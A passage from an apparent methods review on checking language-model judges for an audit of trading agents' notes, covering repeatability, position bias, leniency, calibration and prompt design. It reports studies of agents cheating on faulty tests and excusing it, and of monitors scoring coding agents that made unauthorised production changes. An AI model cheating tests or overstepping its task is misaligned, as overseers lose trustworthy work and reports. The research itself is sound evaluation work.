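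Finding errors in a long record without being told where to look is harder still. *TRAIL* (Deshpande, Gangal and colleagues, 2025), an early benchmark for this task, uses 148 records of agents at work, in which four experts marked 841 errors. The best model tested, Gemini 2.5 Pro, had a combined accuracy of 11% in identifying the type and location of each error. Models have improved greatly since then, so this figure is mainly of historical interest. It is also a poor guide to the trading audit, where the judge receives two short notes and a list of mechanisms to look for and does not have to search a record that may be too long for its prompt.

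### Two blind judges and a human adjudicator

Having two people read every text is often too expensive. Ozer, Akgul and Chakravorty (2026), in *Do Machines Learn Deviance From Their Peers?*, used two language-model judges and had people code only a random sample of the texts and those on which the judges disagreed. They placed 1,260 agents in teams and gave each one a programming task with a faulty test that no honest solution could pass. In some teams, a scripted teammate said that it had cheated and that everyone did. In others, it described an honest solution or stayed silent. Software detected whether the agents cheated, but the judges and human coders had to read the texts to determine whether the agents called cheating normal and whether they reported the teammate.

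The judges, GPT-5.6 Sol and Grok 4.7, coded each text separately, without knowing which model wrote it or the experimental condition. They disagreed on 85 of 1,452 items, and one author settled these without knowing the model or condition. Another author coded a 20% sample of all the items without seeing the judges' labels. This sample can reveal mistakes shared by both judges, which adjudication misses because it covers only disagreements.

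| Code | Two judges | Human coder and final labels |
|---|---|---|
| Calls cheating normal | 93.0% (kappa 0.52) | 93.5% (kappa 0.41) |
| Reports the teammate | 95.4% (0.89) | 94.0% (0.86) |

Raw agreement is almost the same for both codes, but kappa is much lower for calling cheating normal than for reporting that a teammate cheated. Ozer and colleagues say this is mostly because claims that cheating is normal are rare. The code is probably also harder to apply. For example, one agent wrote that, according to its teammate, cheating on broken tests was the team norm. A coder has to decide whether the agent is adopting this justification or only repeating it. Reports that a teammate cheated are much less open to interpretation.

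How the researchers combined the labels changed the estimated frequency considerably. After adjudication, 13.7% of cheating agents with a dishonest teammate called cheating normal, compared with 3.4% of those with a silent one. When Ozer and colleagues counted only the cases that both judges marked, the figures fell to 7.9% and 2.3%. The difference between the two groups remained clear, so the evidence that the justification spread is stronger than the evidence about how often it did.

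The human sample also supports the difference. The human coder found such claims in 7 of 56 sampled agents with a dishonest teammate and in none of 52 with a silent one, while the final labels gave 7 and 2. However, a kappa of 0.41 suggests that the two groups of seven are not all the same agents.

The blinding was probably incomplete. Ozer and colleagues marked any words an agent had quoted from its teammate's message and told the judges to ignore them. This was a reasonable way to avoid counting the teammate's claim as the agent's own, but the marks could also show the judges that the agent had read such a message. The agents' own references to their teammate would give them a similar clue.

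In the trading audit, the judge's prompt included the price and the fundamental value, so the judge could tell whether each note came from a bubble round. As a check, two people could score a few hundred notes for resale speculation and momentum without being given the price. The notes should come from the same traders in bubble rounds and other rounds. Some notes would still mention the price, but the coders would have no more information than the trader had written down. That many notes should be enough to detect differences of about 0.2, the size of the difference in the judge's scores for both mechanisms.

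## Repeat runs, replaced judges and differences in strictness

Researchers can also check a judge without human labels by having the same notes scored again and comparing the results. Ouyang and Sui used a single DeepSeek judge, whose version they don't name, and report no repeat scoring. Their paper therefore can't show how much a score depends on the run or the model.

The scores can differ between two runs even if nothing has changed. They can also differ because of a prompt detail that shouldn't matter, or because a different model is reading the notes.

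| What changes | How to measure the effect |
|---|---|
| Nothing | Send the identical prompt several times and count how often the same label or score comes back |
| Wording, order or layout | Compare agreement between the two versions with agreement on identical prompts |
| The judge or its version | Have both judges score the same notes, then compare their average scores, rankings and labels |

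### The same prompt twice

A language model normally chooses each word partly at random, and a setting called temperature controls how much. *Reliability without Validity* (Norman, Rivera and Hughes, 2026) tested 21 judges at temperature 0, which removes most of the randomness. Sixteen judges scored the same items three to five times. Their average repeat reliability was 0.943 on MT-Bench, where the judge has to pick the chatbot reply that people preferred. It was 0.911 on JudgeBench, a harder test in which one of the replies is objectively correct.

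Ratings on a scale can be much less repeatable than a choice between two replies. In *JudgeSense*, Bellibatlu, Raff and Zhang (2026) had 25 judges rate the coherence of summaries from 1 to 5. Llama 3 8B gave the same rating twice for every summary, but three DeepSeek V4 judges did so only 63–74% of the time. Ouyang and Sui had a different task and may have used a different version of DeepSeek, but figures like these are a good reason to test the judge.

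Random variation of this kind probably matters little for their main results. Suppose a note's score varies between runs with a standard deviation of 0.2, and there are 30,000 notes from bubble rounds and 30,000 from other rounds. The resulting standard error in the difference between the two averages is

0.2 × √(1/30,000 + 1/30,000) ≈ 0.0016

Even the small differences of around 0.02 in the trading audit are many times larger. The same variation would be a serious problem for anyone interpreting a single trader's score in a single round. Errors that the judge repeats every time are a bigger concern for the averages, because scoring more notes does not remove them.

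### The same judge with a different order or wording

Norman and colleagues tested for one such error, position bias, by showing each pair of replies in both orders. A judge without this bias should choose the first reply half the time. Qwen 3 8B had the highest repeat reliability in the study, 0.992, but the reply in its favoured position won about 69% of the time. For Gemini 2.5 Flash, the figures were 0.988 and about 63%. These were the only two of the 16 judges with both a reliability above 0.95 and a position bias of more than 10 percentage points. A judge that always chose the first reply would be perfectly repeatable, so a judge can be both reliable and biased, though Norman and colleagues call this a paradox. Gemini 2.5 Pro had almost no position bias.

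Newer judges still change their verdicts in response to irrelevant features. Yang, Hou and Yang (2026), in *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement*, found that MiniMax-M2.7 changed 14.7% of its verdicts when they swapped the order of the two replies. *Cheap, Consistent, Calibrated, but Biased?* (2026) ran twelve tests that varied irrelevant features, such as the order of the replies or their emotional tone. The median 2026 judge changed 9.7 more verdicts per 100 than chance would explain, compared with 8.7 for the much older GPT-4o.

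The trading judge reads one trader's notes at a time, so it cannot confuse two replies. Its judgments could still depend on the order of the twenty mechanisms or the wording of its instructions. Bellibatlu and colleagues measured the effect of wording by giving each item to a judge four times, twice with each of two equivalent instructions. They compared the judge's agreement with itself across the two wordings with its agreement on identical prompts. Rewording reduced agreement by 18 percentage points for coherence ratings and by 6 for yes-or-no questions about whether a statement was true. When they merged the five coherence ratings into "high" and "low", the loss fell to 7 points, so most of the extra instability came from the number of available ratings.

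The subtraction can mislead when a judge is erratic to begin with:

| Judge | Identical prompts | Reworded prompts | Apparent cost of rewording |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 99.8% | 79.2% | 20.6 points |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash (one of two versions tested) | 63.0% | 62.8% | 0.2 points |

Rewording hardly lowers DeepSeek's agreement, but only because its agreement across repeat runs was already low. Haiku's ratings agree more often than DeepSeek's even after rewording. Bellibatlu and colleagues therefore don't interpret the drop in agreement from rewording for any judge whose repeat agreement on a task is below 90%.

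They also ran Haiku through an agent program that submitted the summaries in batches of fifty. Its repeat agreement on coherence dropped from 99.8% to 68.4%. The program did not let them control temperature, so batching may not be the only cause. But the trading judge also scores twenty mechanisms in one reply, and it would be worth checking whether it gives the same scores when it scores one mechanism at a time.

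### A different judge

A judge that performs well on one task may perform badly on another. Norman and colleagues ranked 21 judges by agreement with the reference labels, and Llama 3.3 70B came 5th on MT-Bench but 20th on JudgeBench, a shift of 15 places, although their abstract gives the maximum as 14. DeepSeek V3.2 fell from 3rd to 13th. The size of these shifts is partly an artefact of close scores on MT-Bench, where all the judges had kappas between 0.38 and 0.51 and a tiny difference can move a judge several places. The gaps on JudgeBench are more meaningful, with kappas of 0.28 for Llama and 0.88 for Claude Opus 4.6.

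Yang and colleagues studied the effect of upgrading a judge. In the Qwen3 family, moving from the smallest model to the next size up raised accuracy on one test from 46% to 62%, but later steps up in size brought no reliable improvement. Neither did any of three successive upgrades of MiniMax M2.

The old and new judges can be similarly accurate and still give different labels. If each labels 80% of notes correctly as "present" or "absent" and they make their mistakes on different notes, they will disagree on 40% of the notes. Replacing the judge halfway through a study could therefore make the labels for early and late notes differ even if the agents had not changed. Companies sometimes update a model without changing its name, as Norman and colleagues point out, so it would be sensible to rescore a fixed sample of notes from time to time.

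### Strict and lenient judges

Two judges can also disagree because one requires more evidence than the other. Apollo Research's *Evaluating LLM Calibration for Coding-Agent Monitoring* (2026) compared 16 models on 2,904 records of coding agents at work. A language model had inserted failures into the records, such as exposed passwords or unauthorised deletions, and the judges rated the severity of each from 1 to 10. Gemini 2.5 Flash tended to give high scores and the Claude models lower ones.

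Apollo Research describes two cases in detail. In one, an agent whose task was to fix a bug and write tests also ran a full production process, which made hard-to-reverse changes to real data. In the other, an agent saved a website token to a shared file, but the token was public by design.

| Judge | Unauthorised production run | Public token |
|---|---|---|
| Reference score | 8 | 2 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 2 | 2 |
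| Claude Opus 4.8 | 5 | 3 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 7 | 1 |
| GPT-5.4 | 7 | 5 |
| GPT-5.5 | 7 | 7 |

If a score of 7 triggers a human review, Sonnet 4.6 sends neither case to a reviewer, GPT-5.5 sends both, and Gemini 2.5 Pro sends only the serious one. Adding a few points to all of Sonnet's scores would not separate the two cases, because it gave them the same score. Apollo Research chose these cases to illustrate disagreement, so they are not typical. The reference scores came from a group of language models that had been told which failure had been inserted, although Apollo Research's staff agreed with 99 of the 100 scores they checked.

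In a mechanism audit, a lenient judge grants a label on weak evidence and so tends to give high scores, which affects how common a mechanism appears. In an invented example, two judges score the same 100 notes for loss aversion, and the lenient one always gives 0.2 more.

| Number of notes | Strict judge | Lenient judge |
|---|---|---|
| 40 | 0.1 | 0.3 |
| 30 | 0.3 | 0.5 |
| 20 | 0.5 | 0.7 |
| 10 | 0.8 | 1.0 |

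If a score of at least 0.5 counts as "present", loss aversion appears in 30% of the notes according to the strict judge and 60% according to the lenient one. Yet both judges rank the notes in the same order, and each could give identical scores on every repeat run. Raising the lenient judge's cut-off to 0.7 would make the two agree on every note. A percentage such as "60% of traders showed loss aversion" is therefore hard to interpret without evidence of how strict the judge is. Ouyang and Sui's comparison of bubble rounds with other rounds is less affected, because a constant 0.2 added to every score would cancel out.

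### Strictness and the ability to discriminate

Several studies have found judges that accept far too much. In *Beyond Consensus*, Jain, Ahmed and colleagues (2025) had 14 models judge whether feedback on students' faulty computer programs was valid. Most models accepted more than 96% of the feedback that human experts considered valid, but rejected less than 25% of the feedback the experts considered invalid. Jain and colleagues call this agreeableness bias. A judge with this bias can still have high overall accuracy, because only about 7.5% of the feedback was invalid. With rates of 96% and 25%, it would be right about 91% of the time.

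The best at rejecting invalid feedback was Gemini 2.5 Pro, at 53.5%, but it also accepted only 83.8% of the valid feedback, the lowest share of any judge. Signal-detection theory, which *Sensitivity or Criterion?* (2026) applies to language models, can help show whether it was better at telling the two apart or merely stricter. If H is the share of valid items the judge accepts and F is the share of invalid items it accepts, then

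d′ = z(H) − z(F) and c = −½ [z(H) + z(F)]

Here z converts a share into a position on the standard normal curve. A higher d′ means better discrimination, and a lower c means more leniency. A judge that accepts 96% of valid and 75% of invalid feedback has a d′ of 1.08 and a c of −1.21. Gemini 2.5 Pro had a d′ of 1.07 and a c of −0.45, so by these measures it was considerably less lenient than this judge but no better at distinguishing valid feedback from invalid.

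These calculations need correct labels. When several judges have scored the same texts, a Rasch model can estimate how strict the judges are relative to each other without correct labels. It treats each score as depending on both the text's quality and the judge's strictness. *Evaluating LLM-as-a-Judge Beyond Score Alignment* (2026) uses this method to compare 17 language models with human raters on 1,600 news summaries. The method can show that one judge is stricter than another, but not which judge is right.

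Another useful test is to give the judge material with nothing to find. In *LLM Judges Have Dark Current*, Usami, Hara and colleagues (2026) showed judges two identical texts and counted how often they preferred one. In the main experiment, two judges with two different prompts never did so in 102 trials each. In an earlier test, Llama 3.1 8B correctly declared a tie for all 40 pairs of ordinary texts but picked a winner in all 80 pairs of blank ones. Pooling these results would give a false-preference rate of 67%, which is wrong for both kinds of text.

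For the trading judge, the equivalent would be ordinary notes that clearly lack a mechanism, such as "Holding four shares and waiting for the next price." The judge apparently recorded zeros for new-era thinking, which suggests that it does not apply every label indiscriminately, but it could still be lenient about other mechanisms.

Telling the judge to be stricter may replace one kind of error with another. Usami and colleagues gave Qwen2.5-32B a stricter prompt, and its rate of false preferences between equally good answers fell from 25.8% to zero. But when one answer was slightly better, the model identified it only 50% of the time, down from 94%. For two other models, though, a stricter prompt reduced correct choices on a different test by only about 1 and 2.5 percentage points.

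### A reliability figure that describes the notes

Some common reliability statistics need only one run and no correct labels, which makes them tempting. Zhu (2026), in *Three Ways Classical Test Theory Can Mislead About LLM Judges*, shows why they can say almost nothing about the judge. Claude Haiku 4.5 read short science answers and decided which of ten claims each one contained. Zhu had constructed the answers, so he knew the correct labels. For the 180 answers with usable verdicts, he calculated a statistic called KR-20:

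KR-20 = K/(K − 1) × (1 − Σ pⱼ(1 − pⱼ) / s²)

K is the number of claims on the checklist, pⱼ is the share of answers credited with claim j, and s² is the variance of the total scores. The result is high when answers that contain one claim tend to contain the others too. The formula does not use the correct labels or a second judge.

Haiku's verdicts gave a KR-20 of 0.5223, and the correct labels gave 0.5231. A perfect judge would therefore have received almost the same figure as Haiku, so 0.52 is not evidence that Haiku is a mediocre judge. In simulations with Haiku's actual error rate of 4.7%, Zhu moved the average KR-20 from 0.01 to 0.68 just by changing how much the answers varied in completeness.

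Mistakes can even raise KR-20. Random errors at Haiku's rates would have lowered it to about 0.47, but Haiku's errors tended to occur together in the same answers, which brought it back up to 0.52. A similar statistic across the twenty trading mechanisms would be especially hard to interpret, because some of them, such as momentum and anchoring, tend to move in opposite directions.

Checked against the correct labels, Haiku accepted 10.4% of the claims that were absent and rejected only 0.1% of those that were present. For example, it credited an answer about refrigerators with mentioning an expansion valve, though the answer mentioned no valve. Five of the 130 claims accounted for 25 of its 85 errors. If leniency is this uneven in a mechanism audit, the judge's average error rate could hide a few mechanisms with very unreliable scores.

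### Clearer scales

An anchored scale describes what each score means. The trading prompt already has anchors for 0, 0.5 and 1, but they are often only a word or two, such as "hinted" or "moderate". More detailed anchors could help. Jia, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *What is Your Agent's GPA?*, used an automated search to rewrite a prompt for judging the quality of agents' plans, favouring versions whose scores varied least between runs. Krippendorff's alpha, a measure of agreement like kappa that works with several runs and numerical scores, rose from 0.628 to 0.814. The prompts that reduced variation often had finer scales and explicit criteria.

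The search optimized only for repeatable scores, not correct ones. Vague instructions make a judge interpret the note afresh each time, so its scores vary, and a simple rule removes that variation whether or not the rule is good. For example, if a new prompt told the trading judge to give 0.5 for the disposition effect whenever a note contains the word "profit", the scores would become almost perfectly repeatable, but a trader who writes "no profit in paying more than 14" would also get 0.5.

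The rise in alpha means the judge must still have been scoring some plans differently from others. A prompt that made it give every plan the same score would also eliminate the variation between runs, but it would not raise alpha, which compares that variation with the variation across plans. Jia and colleagues improved accuracy in a separate exercise with a different optimiser, so those gains can't be credited to the prompts they selected for consistency.

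### Calibration notes

Calibration items are texts with known labels that researchers use to measure a judge's errors and correct for them. Jain and colleagues start from a simple equation. If g is the true share of valid items, the share that the judge accepts is

q = g × sensitivity + (1 − g) × (1 − specificity)

Solving for g gives the corrected share:

g = (q + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

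Suppose a judge of traders' notes has the same error rates as Haiku in Zhu's test, with a sensitivity of 99.9% and a specificity of 89.6%. If it finds loss aversion in 30% of notes, correcting for those error rates lowers the figure to about 22%. Jain and colleagues estimated the error rates of all 14 judges together, using human labels for the feedback from five models. Their largest error in estimating the share of valid feedback was then 1.2 percentage points, compared with 17.6 for the worst single judge.

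The correction works much less well for a very lenient judge because it magnifies errors in the observed rate. With a sensitivity of 96% and a specificity of 25%, these errors become almost five times as large: an observed rate of 80% gives a corrected rate of 24%, but an observed rate of 82% gives 33%. Jain and colleagues also assume that a judge's error rates are the same for every model's output. In a trading audit, these rates could differ between mechanisms and between traders, so the calibration notes would need to cover both.

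### Panels of judges

Averaging repeated runs of one judge removes random variation, but not mistakes that the judge makes every time. Suppose a judge labels 80% of notes correctly and researchers take the majority label from three runs. If errors were independent across runs, the majority would be right 89.6% of the time (0.8³ + 3 × 0.8² × 0.2). Yang and colleagues estimated that the correlation between errors in runs of the same model was 0.94–0.97 for Qwen3 judges and 0.66–0.71 for MiniMax judges on one test. Under their statistical model, the majority would be right 80.0% of the time at a correlation of 0.95 and 80.5% of the time at a correlation of 0.7.

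In Apollo Research's test, averaging the scores of two or more models consistently worked better than running one model repeatedly, because the models' biases partly cancelled out. It is better to combine models from different companies, since errors within a family were still strongly correlated (up to 0.78 among the Claude models and 0.76 for GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.5). The best panel of three was off by 0.82 points on average, a fairly modest improvement on 0.90 for the best single judge. Even this may be optimistic, because Apollo Research selected the best panels on the same data it used to evaluate them.

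*How Much Do LLM-as-a-Judge Design Choices Matter?* (2026) tested panels of two to five judges and found that adding a second judge reduced bias the most, with smaller reductions after that. Bias fell further when the judges differed in other design settings as well as in model.

A majority vote does little to correct leniency that most of the judges share. In Jain and colleagues' study, the majority of the 14 judges rejected only 19.2% of invalid feedback. Rejecting an item when at least four judges voted against it raised this to 30.9%, while the panel still accepted 95.5% of valid feedback. They needed human labels to find that four was the best threshold.

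Agreement within a panel can also make its labels look more certain than they are. Yang and colleagues found that even juries of different models did worse than they would have if the models' errors had been independent. Bellibatlu and colleagues cite an estimate by Kohli that nine leading judges from seven model families provided about as much information as two independent ones. If all nine found resale speculation in a trader's plan, their agreement would be much weaker evidence than the same verdict from nine independent judges.

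## How the list of mechanisms and the prompt shape the scores

Judges from different companies can also agree because they all received the same prompt. A vague definition or a badly built scale may push every judge's scores in the same direction, and neither repeat runs nor a larger panel will reveal the distortion. It is called taxonomy bias when it comes from the choice, wording or scaling of the mechanisms on the list. Ouyang and Sui print their whole prompt, so readers can check it for such problems.

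### The trading prompt, item by item

The table lists seven features of the prompt that could distort the scores. "Possible" means the trading study's results neither establish the distortion nor rule it out.

| Feature of the prompt | What could go wrong | Status |
|---|---|---|
| It announces an audit for biases, and its sample reply finds some | The judge finds biases on weak evidence | Possible |
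| It gives the price, the fundamental value and recent returns | The same note scores differently in bubble rounds | Possible |
| It identifies the trader's model | Scores reflect the model's reputation | Possible here; shown elsewhere for information about authors |
| It asks for twenty overlapping scores in one reply | Scores become less consistent or influence each other | Possible here; related effects shown with other judges |
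| Some scales run in opposite directions | The judge reverses a score | Possible |
| The label "unobserved" has no number | Silence counts as evidence | The gap is certain, its effect unknown; shown with other judges |
| It supplies both notes but asks for one set of scores | The score for one note draws on the other | Possible |

A judge told to look for biases may find them more readily than a neutral reader would, and the sample reply could add to this. Its summary lists three main biases (the disposition effect, overconfidence and herding), answers "yes" to bubble awareness and describes the trader's strategy as "exploit". This is close to Ouyang and Sui's conclusion, so the prompt included a version of that conclusion every time the judge scored a note. But the sample reply can't explain all the results, because it also lists overconfidence and herding, whose scores hardly differ between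 bubble rounds and other rounds.

The sample reply also puts each score before the quotations that support it, so a judge that follows this format chooses the score before it looks for evidence. A simple program could still flag every positive score that has no quotation, or whose quotation does not appear in the note.

The price is a more serious problem, because the judge can tell from it which notes come from bubble rounds. Suppose a trader writes, "Buy two shares now and sell them to later buyers at a higher price." At a price of 12, this could be an ordinary bet that the price will return to 14. At 18, it fits the greater fool theory, the popular name given in the definition. A judge might reasonably score the note 0.5 in the first case and 1.0 in the second. If it did so for two notes in five, the average score would rise by 0.2 in bubble rounds without any change in what traders wrote,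 which is close to the reported rise of 0.213 in the insights.

Including the price in the prompt can help the judge understand a very short note. But the researchers already have the price in their data and can combine it with the scores afterwards. They can also test how the price affects the scores by scoring the same notes twice, once with a price of 12 in the prompt and once with 18.

Hiding the price would not fix scales that depend on it. The middle score for anchoring goes to a trader who "recognizes overvaluation", which is only possible when the share is overvalued. A trader who always reasons from the fundamental value of 14 might score 1.0 in a normal round, then 0.5 in a bubble round for writing that a price of 18 is too high. If this happened to about 15% of plans, it would account for the whole fall of 0.073 that Ouyang and Sui interpret as traders abandoning the fundamental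 value. The scale could also raise scores in a bubble, because a trend follower who notices the overvaluation moves up from 0 to 0.5.

The disposition effect score has a similar problem. Ouyang and Sui treat a trader's original four shares as if it had bought them at 14, so a trader who has bought no others has a gain almost exactly when there is a bubble. In bubble rounds, such traders have more opportunity to write about locking in profits, which earns half marks. So the higher score in those rounds doesn't show that the underlying tendency "intensifies", as Ouyang and Sui put it.

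The trader's identifier is in a field called "LM_id", which presumably holds the model's name. Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *A Judge Should Know What Changed*, cite earlier work in which information about an author shifted judges' verdicts. If the judge consistently favored or disfavored one model, the effect would mostly cancel out of the bubble comparison, because each trader has its own baseline. It would still distort a ranking of models by bias, and leaving the name out has no downside.

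### What the numbers on each scale mean

The momentum and anchoring scales run in opposite directions, and their names make them easy to confuse. On "momentum vs newswatcher", a score of 1.0 means momentum, the first item in the name, but on "extrapolation vs anchor" it means anchoring, the second. Ouyang and Sui read the anchoring scale in both directions. When they discuss the audit, a lower score means more extrapolation, but when they discuss the prompt experiments, they take a drop in the "score" as a sign of less extrapolation, though that drop was probably in the market price. Flipping the scale and rescoring a sample of notes would show whether the judge makes the same mistake.

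Some of the scales produce ambiguous scores or averages. The narrative tone score measures the intensity of emotional language, so a euphoric note and a panicked one can both get 1.0. For asymmetric information, a trader who claims to know more than others gets 1.0, one who admits to knowing less gets 0.5, and one who doesn't mention the subject gets 0. An average of 0.5 could therefore come from a market where every trader admits to knowing less, or from one where half claim to know more and half don't mention the subject.

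At least fourteen of the twenty mechanisms include the label "unobserved", but their rules don't assign it a number. The scores for a note such as "Holding four shares and waiting for the next price" therefore depend on which number the judge chooses. If the judge scores silence as 0 throughout, the note counts as pure extrapolation on the anchoring scale and as attention to fundamentals on the momentum scale, though the trader expressed neither. If the judge uses 0.5 instead, the trader seems to have recognised an overvaluation.

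Judges can give a middle score when they have too little evidence. In *Multi-Dimensional Behavioral Evaluation of Agentic Stock Prediction Systems* (Al Ridhawi, Haj Ali and Al Osman, 2026), three judges rated how well a forecasting system recovered from its errors, on a scale from 1 to 5. In calm periods with no significant errors, all three noted that they had too little evidence and gave a 3, which the scale defined as acceptable performance with identifiable weaknesses.

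The number of mechanisms also matters. In a pilot by Al Ridhawi and colleagues, agreement between the judges (Krippendorff's alpha) averaged 0.62 with eight dimensions, compared with 0.74–0.85 for the six they ended up using. A version with four dimensions combined failures that needed different corrections. Their task was different from the trading audit, so their results don't show that twenty mechanisms is too many, but they are a good reason to test a shorter list.

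Several of the twenty mechanisms overlap heavily. Feedback trading, for example, is trend following with no fundamental justification, but in the insights the momentum score rose by 0.181 in bubble rounds and the feedback-trading score by only 0.021. The judge may have noticed that most trend followers also mentioned the fundamental value. Or the two scales may have different zero points, since "newswatching" is an odd idea in a market where the fundamental value never changes. The published scores don't show which explanation is right, and a reader who saw only the feedback-trading score would think trend following was much less important than a reader who saw only the momentum score.

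If the judge read both notes each time it scored one of them, a statement in the insights could also have raised the score for the plan. Even so, the two sets of scores differed. During bubbles, narrative tone rose in the plans and fell in the insights. The judge's saved quotations would show which note it relied on for each score.

### Edits with known effects

Researchers can test whether such problems affect the scores by editing a note in a way that should have a known effect. A valid score should change when the meaning changes, but not when only the wording does. Chen and colleagues tested both requirements on seven judges that graded whether scientific sentences claimed more than their evidence supported. Some edits changed only the format, style or order of a sentence. Others extended a claim about one river basin to all basins, or turned "may improve" into "substantially and consistently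 improves".

Three people read 478 edited pairs without knowing which sentence was the original. Chen and colleagues kept only the edits that a majority read as intended.

| Judge | Verdict unchanged after rewording | Verdict changed after a change of meaning |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.917 | 0.561 |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 0.906 | 0.245 |
| Llama 4 Scout | 0.979 | 0.093 |
| Average of all seven | 0.945 | 0.319 |

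The judges missed about two-thirds of the changes in meaning, so stability under rewording is not enough to establish validity.

The first column is high partly because Chen and colleagues chose the cut-offs that turned the judges' grades into verdicts so that at least 90% of verdicts would stay the same after rewording. Looser cut-offs would have caught more changes in meaning but also caused more false alarms. The judges did respond to meaning, since they changed their verdicts almost six times as often for these edits as for rewording. Most of the seven judges were small or inexpensive models, and stronger ones may do better.

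The judges detected the removal of a hedge such as "may" only 21% of the time, the lowest rate for any kind of edit. This is the most worrying result for the trading audit, because in the trading taxonomy a hedge can separate a score of 0.5 for resale speculation from a score of 1.0, and a judge that misses hedges will often assign the wrong one.

The same test would be easy to run on traders' notes. In this invented example, the original note, "Buy two shares now and sell them to later buyers at a higher price", scores 1.0 for resale speculation.

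| Edit | Result | Expected score |
|---|---|---|
| Reorder the note | "Sell to later buyers at a higher price the two shares I buy now." | 1.0 |
| Change the price in the prompt from 12 to 18 | The note stays the same | 1.0 |
| Add a hedge | "Buy two shares now, as later buyers might pay a higher price." | 0.5 |
| Replace the reason | "Buy two shares now and keep them for the buy-back." | 0 |

People should check the edits before anyone uses them to test a judge. Chen and colleagues had a language model write theirs, and it often changed the meaning by accident. For example, it lengthened sentences with phrases such as "as is well known", which adds a claim. In about two-thirds of the first batch of 46 lengthened sentences, a majority of readers saw a change in the strength of the claim.

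Al Ridhawi and colleagues also used edits to test whether changing one kind of behaviour changes only the score for that behaviour. Their forecasting system classifies the state of the stock market, sends the data to one of two predictive models and adjusts its own settings each day. It writes no plans, so the judges read numerical logs that each cover five days. The researchers corrupted each of 60 logs in six ways, one at a time. For instance, they reversed the system's label for the market but left the figures behind the label unchanged. The scores in the table are from GPT 5.4, one of the three judges.

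| What the corrupted log shows | Score it should lower | Change in that score | Average change in the other five |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong label for the market's state | Market detection | −2.4 | −0.3 |
| Data sent to the wrong model | Routing | −2.1 | −0.4 |
| No adjustments | Adaptation | −1.9 | −0.2 |
| No extra caution in volatile markets | Risk calibration | −1.7 | −0.3 |
| Contradictory actions | Coherence | −2.2 | −0.5 |
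| No correction after errors | Error recovery | −1.6 | −0.2 |

The targeted score always fell by much more than the others, which is good evidence that the judge could tell the six dimensions apart. The other five scores also changed somewhat. Al Ridhawi and colleagues argue that this is expected, because a mistake early in the chain makes later decisions worse. That is reasonable, but a judge that marks everything down after spotting one error would produce a similar pattern. The averages can also hide a large effect, since a mean change of −0.5 across five scores could be a fall of 2.5 in one and no change in the rest. Reporting all thirty off-target changes would help separate these explanations.

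*BabelJudge* (2026) applies a similar method to records of agents using software tools, with nine kinds of damage, such as altering one value in a tool call or deleting a step. In both studies the damage is fairly blunt. A trader's shift from buying for value to buying for resale may be expressed in only a few words, so the trading taxonomy needs its own edits. Twenty mechanisms would give a 20-by-20 table of effects, in which 20 should be large and the other 380 mostly small. Large effects outside the expected 20 would show which mechanisms the judge can't distinguish.

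### Mentioning a mechanism without adopting it

A judge can also go wrong by answering a slightly different question from the one the researchers care about. In June 2026, Carson Rodrigues reported that AI agents that read each other's messages spread false facts to one another. A later version of the paper, *A Contradiction Judge Counted Reported Teammate Errors as Hallucinations* (Rodrigues, 2026), withdraws this claim.

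In these experiments, three agents planned a trip together, and the booking agent's instructions named the wrong destination. A judge flagged any statement that was incompatible with the true facts. In a revised version, the average share of facts flagged rose from 0.289 when the agents worked without messages to 0.554 when each received everything the others wrote. But the judge would also flag a statement that pointed out someone else's mistake. For example, if an agent wrote that the booking record lists Lisbon although the task says Barcelona, the judge would flag this as an error about the destination.

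Rodrigues had three new judges relabel the saved outputs of the revised experiment. For each fact, they decided whether the agent asserted a wrong value, attributed a wrong value to another source, asserted the correct value or didn't mention the fact. Sharing messages raised the rate of wrong values by 0.20 when every mention counted. The rate changed by −0.02, which was not statistically significant, when only the agents' own assertions counted. Of 50 outputs from the booking agent's teammates, 49 attributed the wrong destination to another source and one gave the correct destination.

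These labels also come from language models, and no person has checked them yet. In new trials in November, the change in asserted errors was −0.05 when two judges had to agree and +0.02 when one was enough, so its direction is uncertain. Both changes are much smaller than the original increase of 0.265.

This error is especially damaging because it depends on the experimental condition. Agents who can read each other's messages have more errors to report, and traders in a bubble have more speculation to write about, whether or not they take part in it. The insights are particularly prone to this error because the trading instructions ask for lessons learned and mistakes to avoid. A trader might write, "I lost money buying at 18 to resell, so never pay more than 14." This is an explicit statement about resale, but it rejects the strategy. The definition of resale speculation requires the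 trader to expect a resale, so a careful judge would give the note 0. But the scoring rule doesn't cover rejected strategies, so a less careful judge could give it 1.0.

### A fixed list or categories from the data

Even a perfect judge can't score a mechanism that isn't on its list. Ouyang and Sui's traders, for example, can earn 5 units of cash for each accurate forecast. Over 20 rounds, a trader makes 63 forecasts that fall within the session, worth up to 315 units, compared with 156 units for its starting cash and shares. A trader could therefore have good reason to keep the price predictable, perhaps by trading to push it towards its own forecast. None of the twenty mechanisms covers this, so the judge could mention it only in a brief comment or summary.

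The alternative is to draw the categories from the texts. In *Insights Generator* (Manglik, Kalmath and colleagues, 2026), some language-model agents read a sample of records and propose patterns, then others test each pattern on the whole collection. In one case, the system reported that 94 of 112 wrong answers that used Python came from code that ran without errors but implemented the wrong mathematical model. A general list of software errors might easily leave out this kind of error.

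Six engineers each spent 90 minutes improving a spreadsheet agent with the help of one of these reports, and raised its average success rate from 27% to 57%. Six others with a report from a competing system reached 43%. But all the engineers in a group received the same report, so the experiment doesn't show whether a second run would find the same patterns. The testing step also includes the records that suggested each pattern, which makes it somewhat easier for a coincidental pattern to pass.

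In *Agentic CLEAR*, Yehudai, Eden and Shmueli-Scheuer (2026) describe a system that has a judge criticise each record, then groups the criticisms into categories of recurring problems. They found that the categories depend considerably on the judge. On the same records, the open-weight model OSS-120B tended to report broad operational problems, such as redundant searches, while GPT-5 more often reported faulty logic and missing verification.

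Yehudai and colleagues also compared the results with the fixed taxonomy that human experts used to annotate agent errors in *TRAIL*. GPT-5's categories covered all 12 relevant error types, and OSS-120B's covered 10. Assigning the categories to individual records was less reliable. On an F1 score, which penalises both missed errors and false alarms, GPT-5 reached 0.497, only slightly above the 0.459 from always predicting the four most common types. Its advantage was clearer when rare types counted as much as common ones (0.459, against 0.288 for random guesses).

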